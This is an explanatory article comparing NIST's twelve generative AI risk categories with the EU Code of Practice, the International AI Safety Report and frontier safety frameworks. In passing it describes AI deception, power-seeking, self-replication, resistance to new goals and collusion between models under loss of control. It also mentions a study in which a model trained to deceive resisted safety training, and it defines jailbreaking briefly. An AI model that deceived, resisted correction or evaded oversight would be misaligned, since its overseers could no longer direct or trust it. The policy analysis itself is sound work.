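# NIST's twelve generative AI risk categories compared with EU and industry risk taxonomies

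## Four kinds of document that sort the risks of AI

A risk taxonomy sorts the ways a technology may do harm into named categories. Several now exist for artificial intelligence (AI). In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards, published one that names twelve risks of generative AI, meaning AI models that produce text, images, audio and video. The European Union has one for the makers of the most advanced models, an international group of scientists has one for policymakers, and the larger AI developers have their own. These taxonomies overlap but divide the risks differently, and the consequences of listing a risk vary between them.

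One example is software that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. A user supplies an ordinary photograph, and the software returns a realistic picture or video of that person undressed or in a sexual scene. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Grok, the AI assistant on the social media platform X, caused an international outcry that year after users generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors. The *International AI Safety Report* (the Report; Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% of respondents said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

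Such images fall into the eleventh of the twelve categories in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. The category, "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content", also includes child sexual abuse material. The images are less prominent in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code includes them among many examples that a provider should draw on when it lists the risks its model might pose. Bengio and colleagues discuss them under criminal activity, alongside fraud, extortion and defamation.

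In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do about them. Developers build these frameworks around dangerous abilities of their most capable models, so the frameworks have no obvious place for tools that make harmful synthetic images. Bengio and colleagues point out that these tools are often free or cheap and need no technical expertise.

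### The four documents compared

| | Generative AI Profile | The Code (safety chapter) | The Report | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | NIST | Independent experts whom the European Commission appointed | More than 30 writers, with Yoshua Bengio as chair | Each developer for itself |
| Date | July 2024 | July 2025 | February 2026 (second edition) | Various; 12 companies published or updated one in 2025 |
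| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act | None | Mostly voluntary |
| Addressee | Any organisation that builds or uses generative AI | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Policymakers | The developer itself |
| Unit of analysis | Models, systems and their uses | The model | Models and systems, and their spread through society | The developer's own models, by capability |
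| What follows from a listed risk | Suggested actions | Assessment, and no release unless the risk is acceptable | No duty; a summary of the evidence | Stronger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches a set level |

NIST wrote the Generative AI Profile as a companion to its general, voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. In NIST's vocabulary, a profile applies the framework to one setting or technology. The Generative AI Profile lists twelve risks, then suggests actions under the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). NIST leaves organisations free to tailor their measurements and to put their resources where harm looks most likely or most severe. The 2023 framework covers the use of AI as well as its design and development, so it is meant for a hospital that licenses a chatbot as well as the company that trained it. NIST also considers risks beyond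 a single model. These may arise in the system around the model, in one particular use, or across what NIST calls the ecosystem, for instance when many employers screen applicants with the same model and all make the same mistakes.

The Code puts more pressure on the companies it addresses. The Commission released it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the third deals with severe risks. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding and requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate the risks those models pose. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, signing brings a presumption of conformity, which means that regulators will assume a provider that adheres to the Code complies with the Act, while a provider that does not sign must prove compliance some other way. By the end of July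 2025, Meta had said it would not sign, and OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support. The Commission began enforcing AI Act rules only on 2 August 2026, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The safety chapter applies to few companies. The Act presumes that a model belongs to the most advanced class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered, and they warned that a fixed threshold might soon include hundreds of models. The chapter applies to models, not the products that other firms build on them, but under the European Commission's text, a provider must consider the surrounding software as far as it can reasonably foresee it.

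Governments initiated the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advise him. The report makes no policy recommendations. Its 2026 edition covers only emerging risks, meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The report states that including a risk does not necessarily imply that it is likely, severe or in need of policy action. Its table of contents is therefore not a ranking, and a harm may be serious even if it is omitted.

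Bengio and colleagues define a frontier safety framework as a set of protocols, typically in if-then form, that specifies which measures a developer will take when its systems reach predefined thresholds. A capability threshold might be the point at which a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Each company writes its own framework, addressed to itself, which is an obvious weakness. In July 2025 CSET noted that, according to recent assessments, leading developers had almost universally left their thresholds of acceptable risk undefined. Signatories to the Code must now adopt a framework, define measurable levels of risk in it and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy, but they still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

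### What a list of risks is for

At its simplest, a taxonomy is a checklist that helps people avoid overlooking a kind of harm. It also gives engineers, lawyers and regulators common words and helps an organisation divide the work among its staff. But it cannot measure risk. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences, and the AI Act likewise combines the probability of harm with its severity. A category such as "Data Privacy" has neither a probability nor a severity until someone considers a particular model in a particular use.

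The categories also overlap. In a footnote, NIST groups its twelve risks another way, under technical failure, misuse by people and effects on society, and lists data privacy under all three. A model can leak personal data through a fault, a stalker can use it to piece together someone's address, and the mass collection of training data can reduce everyone's privacy. Where an assessor places a privacy risk depends more on the cause they are looking for than on the privacy loss itself.

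The four documents differ most in what follows when a risk is listed. The Generative AI Profile offers advice on the risks it lists. A signatory of the European Commission's Code that identifies a risk as systemic must analyse it, estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be, and decide by criteria fixed beforehand whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the model again. Every signatory must follow this process for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and materials; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For any other risk, including intimate images, these duties apply only if the signatory concludes that the risk is systemic.

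Adding a fifth compulsory risk to the Code would require new tests from every signatory and might delay a model's release, whereas NIST could add a thirteenth category without imposing a duty on anyone. This probably explains part of why NIST's list is longer, whatever the drafters of each list thought of the harms they left out.

The law can still treat a risk strictly when a list gives it only a modest place. The EU has since banned the image software outright, with effect from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* (2026) places the new provisions in Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibits certain practices and is separate from the Code. The ban applies to AI systems, not models. It covers systems that a company markets for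 nudification or without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times's *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Hazards, sources and harms

Some of the apparent disagreement between the lists arises because people use the word "risk" for several distinct things. A harm is the damage that someone or something suffers. NIST observes that harm presumes a baseline, so AI has harmed a person if it has left them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. A source of risk comes earlier in the chain of causes, and the European Commission defines it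 as a factor that, alone or in combination with others, might give rise to a systemic risk.

For AI-generated intimate images, the sources of risk include a model's ability to render realistic bodies, the lack of a filter on its outputs, and training data that already contain such pictures. The hazard is a pupil making an intimate image of a classmate and passing it round the school. The harm is the effect on the classmate, which NIST says can include declining mental health, substance abuse and suicidal thoughts. An assessor could list this one case by its source ("weak safeguards"), its hazard ("abusive content") or its harm ("psychological injury"), and a reader who compared only the headings would count three different risks.

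NIST says it labelled each risk by "the outcome, object, or source", so its categories refer to different points in the chain. Environmental Impacts names an outcome, Data Privacy names the thing in danger, and Value Chain and Component Integration names a source, namely datasets and models that a firm obtains from others without proper checks. The Code separates types of risk from their sources more strictly. One part of an appendix lists the types (risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), and another divides the sources into a model's capabilities, its propensities or tendencies, and the setting in which people use it.

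Confabulation, or false content that a model presents with confidence, is the second of NIST's twelve risks. In the European Commission's text, the tendency to "hallucinate" is a propensity, which makes it a possible source of systemic risk and not a risk in its own right. Bengio and colleagues treat fabricated information as a failure of reliability. A crosswalk (a table that matches the entries of one list with those of another) based on headings alone would correctly show no counterpart to confabulation among the Code's four compulsory risks. But it would leave out that signatories are supposed to consider the tendency as a possible cause of systemic risk.

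### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The phrase "systemic risk" needs similar care, because it is a legal term in the EU and an ordinary description in the Report. Under the AI Act, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale from the model to the products and services that depend on it. This definition applies however the damage comes about, so a terrorist's misuse of a model can qualify as readily as an accident.

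Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, use "systemic risks" to mean risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the AI Act uses the phrase differently. They distinguish these risks from malicious use and malfunctions. Their systemic category covers only two subjects, the effects of AI on the labour market and on human autonomy (people's ability to make informed choices and act on them).

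The EU's and the Report's uses of "systemic risk" overlap little. The EU treats four risks as systemic in every case, and the Report lists none of them under its systemic heading. It classes weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. Mass unemployment is a systemic risk almost by definition in the Report, but it would count as one in EU law only if it passed the Act's test. NIST uses the phrase as a label for a group of risks only once, in its footnote on alternative groupings, where it covers data privacy, environmental impacts and intellectual property. That use is close to the Report's because NIST took the grouping partly from the Report's interim version.

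### Where the comparison leads

Comparing NIST's list with the others raises questions about where it is broader and why, what it omits, and whether the lists are converging. Environmental impacts and intellectual property are among NIST's twelve categories but not the Code's compulsory four, perhaps because the drafters thought the harm less grave or because another law already dealt with it. Loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system, has no category of its own in NIST's list, although every signatory of the Code's safety chapter must assess it; in 2024 NIST restricted itself to risks for which evidence already existed. The lists could come to share names but not definitions, or share both and still lead to different consequences. NIST and the EU both list CBRN weapons, but the same worrying test result calls for a suggested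 action under the Generative AI Profile and can keep a model off the market under the Code.

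## How NIST chose its twelve categories

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to have NIST write a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI. NIST opened a public working group to gather advice, and in its April 2024 draft, it credited the group with identifying the same twelve risks. Commenters on that draft included Amazon, the American Bankers Association, three music-industry bodies and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The comment period closed on 2 June, and NIST published the final version on 26 July, according to its *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*.

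### The twelve categories

The table condenses the definitions in Section 2 of the final text.

| | Category | What NIST means by it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or design abilities that could help someone make CBRN weapons or other dangerous materials |
| 2 | Confabulation | False content that a model presents with confidence and that may mislead users |
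| 3 | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Easier production of threatening, radicalising or hateful material, and of advice to commit self-harm or crimes |
| 4 | Data Privacy | Effects of leaking, misusing or re-identifying personal and other sensitive data |
| 5 | Environmental Impacts | Effects on ecosystems of the heavy computing that models need in training and use |
| 6 | Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Stronger social biases, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike |
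| 7 | Human-AI Configuration | Interactions in which people trust a system too much or too little, treat it as human or grow emotionally entangled with it |
| 8 | Information Integrity | Lower barriers to producing and spreading content that blurs fact and fiction, including disinformation campaigns |
| 9 | Information Security | Lower barriers to cyberattacks, and more ways to attack AI systems themselves |
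| 10 | Intellectual Property | Easier copying of protected work without permission, exposure of trade secrets, and plagiarism |
| 11 | Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Easier production of abusive imagery, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| 12 | Value Chain and Component Integration | Use of outside data, models or software that nobody has properly traced or vetted |

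NIST numbers the twelve risks alphabetically, so CBRN's place at the top of the list does not mean NIST considers it the gravest.

### Two tests for inclusion

To enter the list, a risk had to be unique to generative AI or made worse by it. Most of the twelve qualify because generative AI makes them worse. NIST opens six of the definitions with the word "eased" or "lowered", and these six describe old harms, such as forging photographs and breaking into computers, that now take less skill, time or money. NIST concedes that unvetted components are a problem for older AI systems too, but argues that generative AI aggravates the problem because the training data may be too large for people to check, and because training a foundation model (a large model that others adapt to many uses) is so difficult that many firms reuse the same few.

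Confabulation is arguably more distinctive to generative AI. A generative model produces outputs that approximate the statistical patterns of its training data, and a language model does this by predicting the next word or part of a word. The result may be true or false, and can sound equally confident either way.

Some groups doubted that generative AI should have a separate list. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) wanted NIST to treat these risks as extensions of the general AI risks in its 2023 framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) had warned in February that too narrow a focus on generative AI could encourage piecemeal management and cause organisations to overlook important risks. In its final text, NIST partly addressed this concern by telling users that the activities in the 2023 framework already apply to generative AI and that the new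 suggestions add to them.

Under the second test, NIST included only risks that had an "existing empirical evidence base" when it wrote the Profile. It states that speculative risks of more advanced future systems "are not considered". Its reasons are that some risks are unknown and therefore hard to define, outsiders can see little of developers' training data, and the science of measuring AI is immature.

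NIST supports its categories with several kinds of evidence. For Information Integrity, it cites a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread online and briefly moved the stock market. For abusive content, it cites a report that common training datasets contained hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. For Environmental Impacts, it cites an estimate that training one language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights across the United States, though it adds that there is no agreed method for making such estimates.

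The CBRN weapons category shows how loosely NIST applied this test. NIST begins its discussion of the category with "In the future", and it cites research that found the language models of the time gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. NIST apparently accepted a risk if researchers had begun to measure it, even if they had found little evidence of it.

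On that reading, it is harder to explain why NIST has no category for jobs. NIST mentions labour-market effects as an example of a risk that extends beyond any one organisation, but notes that few studies had examined generative AI's effect on employment specifically. In *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024), Jessica Newman, who directs the AI Security Initiative at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, said that numerous groups had suggested a labour-market category and that NIST had ignored them. NIST does not explain the omission. Thin evidence may have been the reason, but NIST had accepted thin evidence for biological weapons.

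### Why the categories overlap

NIST describes four dimensions along which a risk can vary:

- **Stage of the lifecycle.** A risk may arise at any point from design to decommissioning. NIST even advises organisations that retire a system to consider users' emotional attachment to it.
- **Scope.** A risk may belong to a model or system, to one particular use, or to the wider ecosystem.
- **Source.** The cause may be the model's design, training or operation, the behaviour of the people who use it, or the interaction between the two.
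- **Time scale.** A fake intimate image can cause distress at once, whereas disinformation may wear away trust in public institutions over years.

NIST distinguishes its categories by label, not by these dimensions. A privacy loss stays in the same category whatever its stage, scope, source or time scale. The categories overlap because a label may name an outcome, an object or a source.

One of NIST's own examples shows how the categories can overlap. A model summarises a patient's records wrongly, and a doctor who relies on the summary makes an incorrect diagnosis. NIST puts this under Confabulation. If the doctor accepted the summary because the system was usually right, the case also belongs under Human-AI Configuration, where NIST discusses automation bias, or excessive deference to automated systems. If the hospital bought the model without checking how its supplier built it, Value Chain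 and Component Integration applies too. If such errors are more common in records written in a language the model handles badly, so does Harmful Bias or Homogenization. A hospital that logged each incident under a single category would have to choose which of these factors to record.

NIST acknowledges many of these connections. It introduces jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's restrictions, under Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content, and notes that it is also relevant to four other categories: CBRN, privacy, information security and abusive imagery. A model that reproduces passages from its training data may expose personal details or infringe copyright, depending on the passage. The overlap does little harm in a checklist, where a user may just consider the same problem twice. It matters more in a crosswalk, where one entry in another list may correspond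 to several of NIST's.

### Footnote 5

In the April draft, NIST asked commenters whether it should group the twelve risks into technical risks, misuse by people and effects on society. NIST kept the single list in the final text and put the grouping in footnote 5, as "one possible way" for organisations to categorise the risks further. It took the grouping partly from the Report's interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024), published that May.

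| Group | NIST's categories in footnote 5 | Subjects in the interim report |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Confabulation; Dangerous or Violent Recommendations; Data Privacy; Harmful Bias and Homogenization; Value Chain and Component Integration | Faulty products; bias and underrepresentation; loss of control |
| Malicious use | CBRN Information or Capabilities; Data Privacy; Human-AI Configuration; Information Integrity; Information Security; Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Fake content that harms individuals; disinformation and manipulation; cyber offence; dual-use science |
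| Systemic risk | Data Privacy; Environmental; Intellectual Property | Labour markets; the global AI divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright |

NIST followed the interim report's groups more closely than their contents. The interim report lists privacy only as a systemic risk, while NIST places it in all three groups. NIST's systemic group has no entry for jobs, the gap between countries in access to AI, or market concentration, although NIST discusses single points of failure under Harmful Bias or Homogenization. A later report in the same series, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no longer lists privacy, copyright or the environment under its systemic heading.

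The strangest placement is Human-AI Configuration under misuse, which NIST also calls "malicious use". The category's final definition covers people who rely on a system too heavily, avoid it without good reason, mistake it for something human or become attached to it. None of these people means any harm, and some, such as a lonely user who grows dependent on a chatbot, are closer to victims.

The April draft probably explains the placement, because its definition of Human-AI Configuration also covered "abuse, misuse, and unsafe repurposing by humans". Two of the labels in footnote 5, "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" and "Environmental", also come from the draft and were changed in the final list. NIST probably wrote the footnote before settling the definitions and did not update it. The three groups are therefore worth checking against the final definitions before an organisation uses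 them to assign work.

### From the draft to the final text

NIST kept the number of categories at twelve and renamed four of them. "CBRN Information" became "CBRN Information or Capabilities", and its definition now includes design abilities as well as information. "Environmental" became "Environmental Impacts", with a definition that covers operating models as well as training them. NIST moved hate speech out of "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" and into category 3, with violent content. It renamed the rest of that category "Harmful Bias or Homogenization", which moved it from eleventh to sixth in the alphabetical list.

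The Human-AI Configuration category kept its name but lost much of its content after the draft. NIST's draft definition had included misalignment, where a system's goals differ from those its developers or users intended, and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The draft also described an experiment in which researchers taught a model to give deceptive outputs and found that standard safety techniques did not correct it. *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, called for a dedicated category for misalignment. NIST instead removed misalignment and deceptive behaviour from the definition and the experiment from the discussion, which left loss of control without an obvious place in the list.

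The sentence that excludes speculative risks is also new. The draft's overview of risks has no equivalent. NIST does not link this addition to the deletion, and the evidence test does not fully explain the deletion. The deception experiment was empirical evidence, although researchers had deliberately trained the model to deceive.

NIST also broadened what it meant by "generative AI". In the draft, the term generally meant dual-use foundation models, which the executive order defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). The final text refers to generative foundation models and sets no minimum size.

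The suggested actions changed more than the list of risks. Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks* counted more than 400 in the draft, and NIST puts the final number at just over 200. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, attributes over 400 to the final version, but that looks like the draft's figure. Newman, who had criticised the lack of a labour category, told Miller that the final text was clearer and more comprehensive in many places. She also welcomed the addition of threat modelling, in which an organisation works out in advance how someone might attack or misuse its system.

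NIST's suggested actions do not cover the twelve risks evenly, because the working group was limited to four topics: governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure, and content provenance (tracking where a piece of content came from and how it has changed). NIST acknowledges that the actions mainly address these topics and says it may later add parts of the 2023 framework that it left out.

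The effect is visible in the tags that link each action to the risks it addresses. Of the 43 actions in the tables from Manage 1.3 to Manage 4.3, 14 are tagged Information Integrity, many because they concern provenance, and none is tagged Environmental Impacts. An organisation that judged a risk's importance by its number of actions would be following the working group's agenda.

### The case for the list, and what it leaves to the user

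The best argument for NIST's approach is that few organisations train large models, while many use them. A list confined to catastrophic misuse would give little help to the banks, schools, hospitals and law firms among those users. DLA Piper's *NIST releases its Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) describes the Profile as sector-agnostic. A bank can use the categories on false content, privacy and suppliers without expertise in biological weapons. It may also have a legal reason to do so, since Davis Wright Tremaine suggest that organisations that adopt the practices may be able to cite them in defence against claims of negligence, bias or infringement.

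The evidence test serves the same readers, because a compliance officer can more easily justify spending money on a risk with documented cases than on a conjecture, and can check whether the safeguard works. NIST also promised to add risks, including ones it omitted in 2024, as new evidence appeared, though whether it does so depends on federal policy. The open process also had support outside industry. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, written for a consumer advocacy group, Garcia (2024) strongly endorsed NIST's reliance on many kinds of participants.

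The main objection is that NIST does not rank the twelve risks, so organisations cannot tell from the list what to do first. It gives synthetic propaganda, carbon emissions and help with nerve agents the same standing, and an organisation with a small budget cannot act on everything. SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software and information industries, asked NIST to build a risk-based assessment into the Profile. *Comments on NISTs Draft Profile on Generative AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, proposed ordering the actions by how mature the required technology is, because organisations could not yet carry out some of them.

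In the draft, NIST had set a partial order of priority by marking some groups of actions as "foundational" and describing them as the minimum that an organisation should undertake. This ranked the actions rather than the risks, but it gave beginners somewhere to start. NIST dropped the marking from the final text.

NIST leaves users to set their own priorities. The final version suggests that they allocate resources according to the severity and likelihood of negative impacts, wording that was not in the corresponding passage of the draft. NIST also advises organisations to define tiers of risk, keep a hierarchy of identified and expected risks, and plan how they would halt a system whose risk is unacceptable. Leaving the ranking to users is sound because any single ranking would be wrong for a large share of NIST's audience. For a law firm, an invented court case is an urgent problem and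 a model's knowledge of pathogens hardly matters, whereas a developer of biological design software might reasonably reverse that order.

The answer is weaker where users cannot make the estimates it requires. NIST says many of these risks are difficult to estimate, partly because outsiders can see so little of the training data. A company that licenses a model knows its customers and can judge how much a wrong answer would harm them. But it cannot easily judge how often the model will give wrong answers, or how easily a determined user could misuse the model, so it depends on the developer or independent tests for those estimates.

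## How the EU Code decides which risks are systemic

NIST lets each organisation decide which of the twelve risks matter most. A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU's Code must follow a set procedure to decide which risks are systemic, and the European Commission can question the outcome. Measure 2.1 of the chapter describes the procedure, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the official English text. The signatory looks for risks that its own model might pose and adds four that the drafters specified for every signatory.

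### The search for candidate risks

The signatory first lists risks that might come from its model and might be systemic. It works from the Code's five types of risk, which range from public health to society as a whole. The Code also gives examples to draw on, such as major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental harm, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power and abusive sexual images.

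When compiling the list, the signatory must consider outside research, what it knows about its own and similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. It must also consider serious incidents and near misses, which could lead it to reconsider a risk it had neglected. Signatories must tell the AI Office within 15 days if they learn that their model led to an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If one model caused mass discrimination, discrimination could therefore go on the candidate list for the next model.

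The signatory then examines the nature and sources of each candidate risk and keeps the systemic ones. For each of these, it writes scenarios describing how the harm might come about. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, explains that providers go through the process for each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run.

NIST left out speculative risks, but the Code's signatories recognise the precautionary principle, under which incomplete data are no reason to ignore a risk. They agree to extrapolate from current trends in AI research and adoption. A signatory may therefore have to list a risk that its next models are likely to pose, even if nobody has yet documented the harm.

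### The test of high-impact capabilities

A risk counts as systemic only if it has all three characteristics in the AI Act's definition, which the drafters call essential. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

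A systemic risk must be specific to frontier capabilities, which can exclude harms that older or smaller models also cause. Suppose a provider's newest model marks down job applications from women, and small models that anyone can download do the same. The provider could argue that this bias is not specific to frontier capabilities and drop it from its list of systemic risks. Its model might screen far more applicants than the small ones do, but wide use alone does not meet the requirement.

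How many risks drop out depends on how strictly one reads "specific". A strict reading keeps only the risks that arise at the frontier, while a looser one also keeps those that frontier capabilities make worse. The Code gives the looser reading some support by including growth with a model's capabilities and growth with its reach among six further characteristics that help to show a risk is systemic. The other four are that the harm comes quickly, sets off further harms, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people or events to do disproportionate damage. But these six only contribute to the decision, while specificity is essential. The chairs of the drafting groups seem to prefer the strict reading. In a statement accompanying the final text, they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

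CDT, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), had argued that this reading adds a requirement that is not in the AI Act. These duties apply only to the most advanced models, and the Act treats that status as a sign that a model's effects may be large. CDT argued that if providers must also trace each risk to the advanced capabilities, they can overlook how such models amplify familiar harms through sheer scale.

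CDT also disputed that discrimination has little to do with capability, citing research in which larger models were better at processing African-American English but could be more prejudiced against it. The finding concerns one dialect and one kind of bias, but if it holds more widely, some discrimination would count as systemic even under the strict test.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

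Appendix 1.3 sorts the possible sources of systemic risk into three lists. One covers 14 model capabilities, including offensive cyber skills, long-term planning, evading human oversight and automating AI research. Another covers ten propensities, or tendencies, including misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias, "lawlessness" and collusion with other AI models.

An affordance is something in a model's configuration or surroundings that affects what it can do. The Code lists affordances and other features of the setting together in 13 entries, which include access to tools, the number of users, the level of human oversight and how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards.

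The same capability can be useful or dangerous, depending on the factors in the other two lists. A model that finds flaws in software helps the software's owner repair them. If the model also tends to disregard legal limits, and its operator gives it internet access with little supervision, the same skill could lead to an attack. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2024) therefore clarified that capabilities are not risks in themselves.

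The Code treats discrimination as both a source of risk and a risk itself, because it lists bias as a propensity and names non-discrimination among the things at risk. A signatory could watch for bias as a cause of other risks without concluding that discrimination is a systemic risk of its model.

### The four specified risks

Signatories must treat four risks as systemic, whatever their own search finds. The drafters already weighed these risks against the appendices and international practice, so a signatory cannot leave one out by arguing that it fails the test for a particular model. The table paraphrases the definitions of the four risks in Appendix 1.4.

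| Specified risk | Core of the definition | What the drafters include |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | A model enables attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials | Making it significantly easier for malicious actors to obtain, develop or use such weapons or materials, or significantly raising the damage they could do |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Causes such as deception, power-seeking, self-replication, resistance to new goals, and AI that creates or improves other AI on its own |
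| Cyber offence | A model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure | Making attacks significantly easier or more damaging, for example by automating the search for flaws and the writing of code to exploit them |
| Harmful manipulation | A model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Much stronger persuasion, deception or personal targeting, especially over repeated exchanges and where people cannot detect it |

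The definitions of CBRN and cyber offence both require an assessor to judge how much easier or more damaging an attack becomes with the model than without it. A model that only repeats textbook information adds little risk by this measure, even if its answers look alarming.

The definition of harmful manipulation is narrow in another way, because it depends on who is targeted. It would not cover a companion chatbot that manipulates one lonely user into spending money, unless the same thing happened across a large population. The definition of loss of control does not require any particular damage.

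### Measurable tiers and other criteria

Measure 4.1 covers the criteria a signatory uses to decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. For a specified risk, the signatory must use measurable risk tiers defined in terms of the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For cyber offence, a developer might define one tier as the ability to exploit known flaws in poorly defended systems, and a higher tier as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

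The developer must estimate when it expects to have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has already reached, and outline the safeguards each tier would require. It must also leave a safety margin, because a model may gain abilities after testing, testing may not reveal everything it can do, and attackers may get around the safeguards.

For any other systemic risk, the signatory should also use tiers, but may choose different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Tiers are probably unsuitable for discrimination, because bias does not rise through levels of capability as hacking skill does. A signatory might instead limit the difference in error rates between groups of people.

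The specified risks differ from the rest mainly at the identification stage. Once a signatory identifies a risk of either kind, it must test its model for that risk and must normally have independent evaluators test it too. A signatory that decides discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model does not need to set tiers or other criteria for it.

### From six risks to four

The compulsory list took shape over three drafts and a final text.

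| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber offence and manipulation | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of human oversight | No entry of its own | Part of loss of control |
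| Large-scale discrimination | Listed separately | Compulsory where illegal | Optional | Example for the search |
| Child sexual abuse material and intimate images | Question in the survey | For consideration | Optional | Example for the search |

The Commission released the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). The law firm Latham & Watkins counted six types of systemic risk in it, with separate entries for automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, the drafters suggested there might be others, such as risks to public health. The EU AI Office asked in its feedback survey, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which risks to add and how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate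 images, with a limit of 500 characters per answer.

Some respondents thought the list emphasized the wrong harms. CDT (2024) complained that the drafters had put theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood ahead of documented risks to fundamental rights. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, feared in its *EU AI Act* comments on the first draft that work on the listed risks would draw resources away from risks supported by more recent evidence. Both objections resemble NIST's evidence test.

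The second draft followed on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Oliver and colleagues cut the compulsory list to five risks by moving automated AI research into "loss of human oversight", reasoning that it could make AI development less predictable. They kept discrimination on the list but limited it to illegal discrimination that came from a model's own tendencies, so intentional misuse no longer counted. They also required signatories to define an unacceptable level for every systemic risk they identified, including risks not on the compulsory list.

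In the same draft, they explained that they had chosen the list by considering, besides the legal definition, whether international frameworks recognised a risk, whether anyone had shown that it could be assessed, and whether the model's provider could assess it. Discrimination fits the last criterion poorly, since much depends on how an employer or bank uses the model. The AI Office added a note that the list might ultimately belong in its own guidelines, because systemic risk had to mean the same thing for companies that did not sign the Code.

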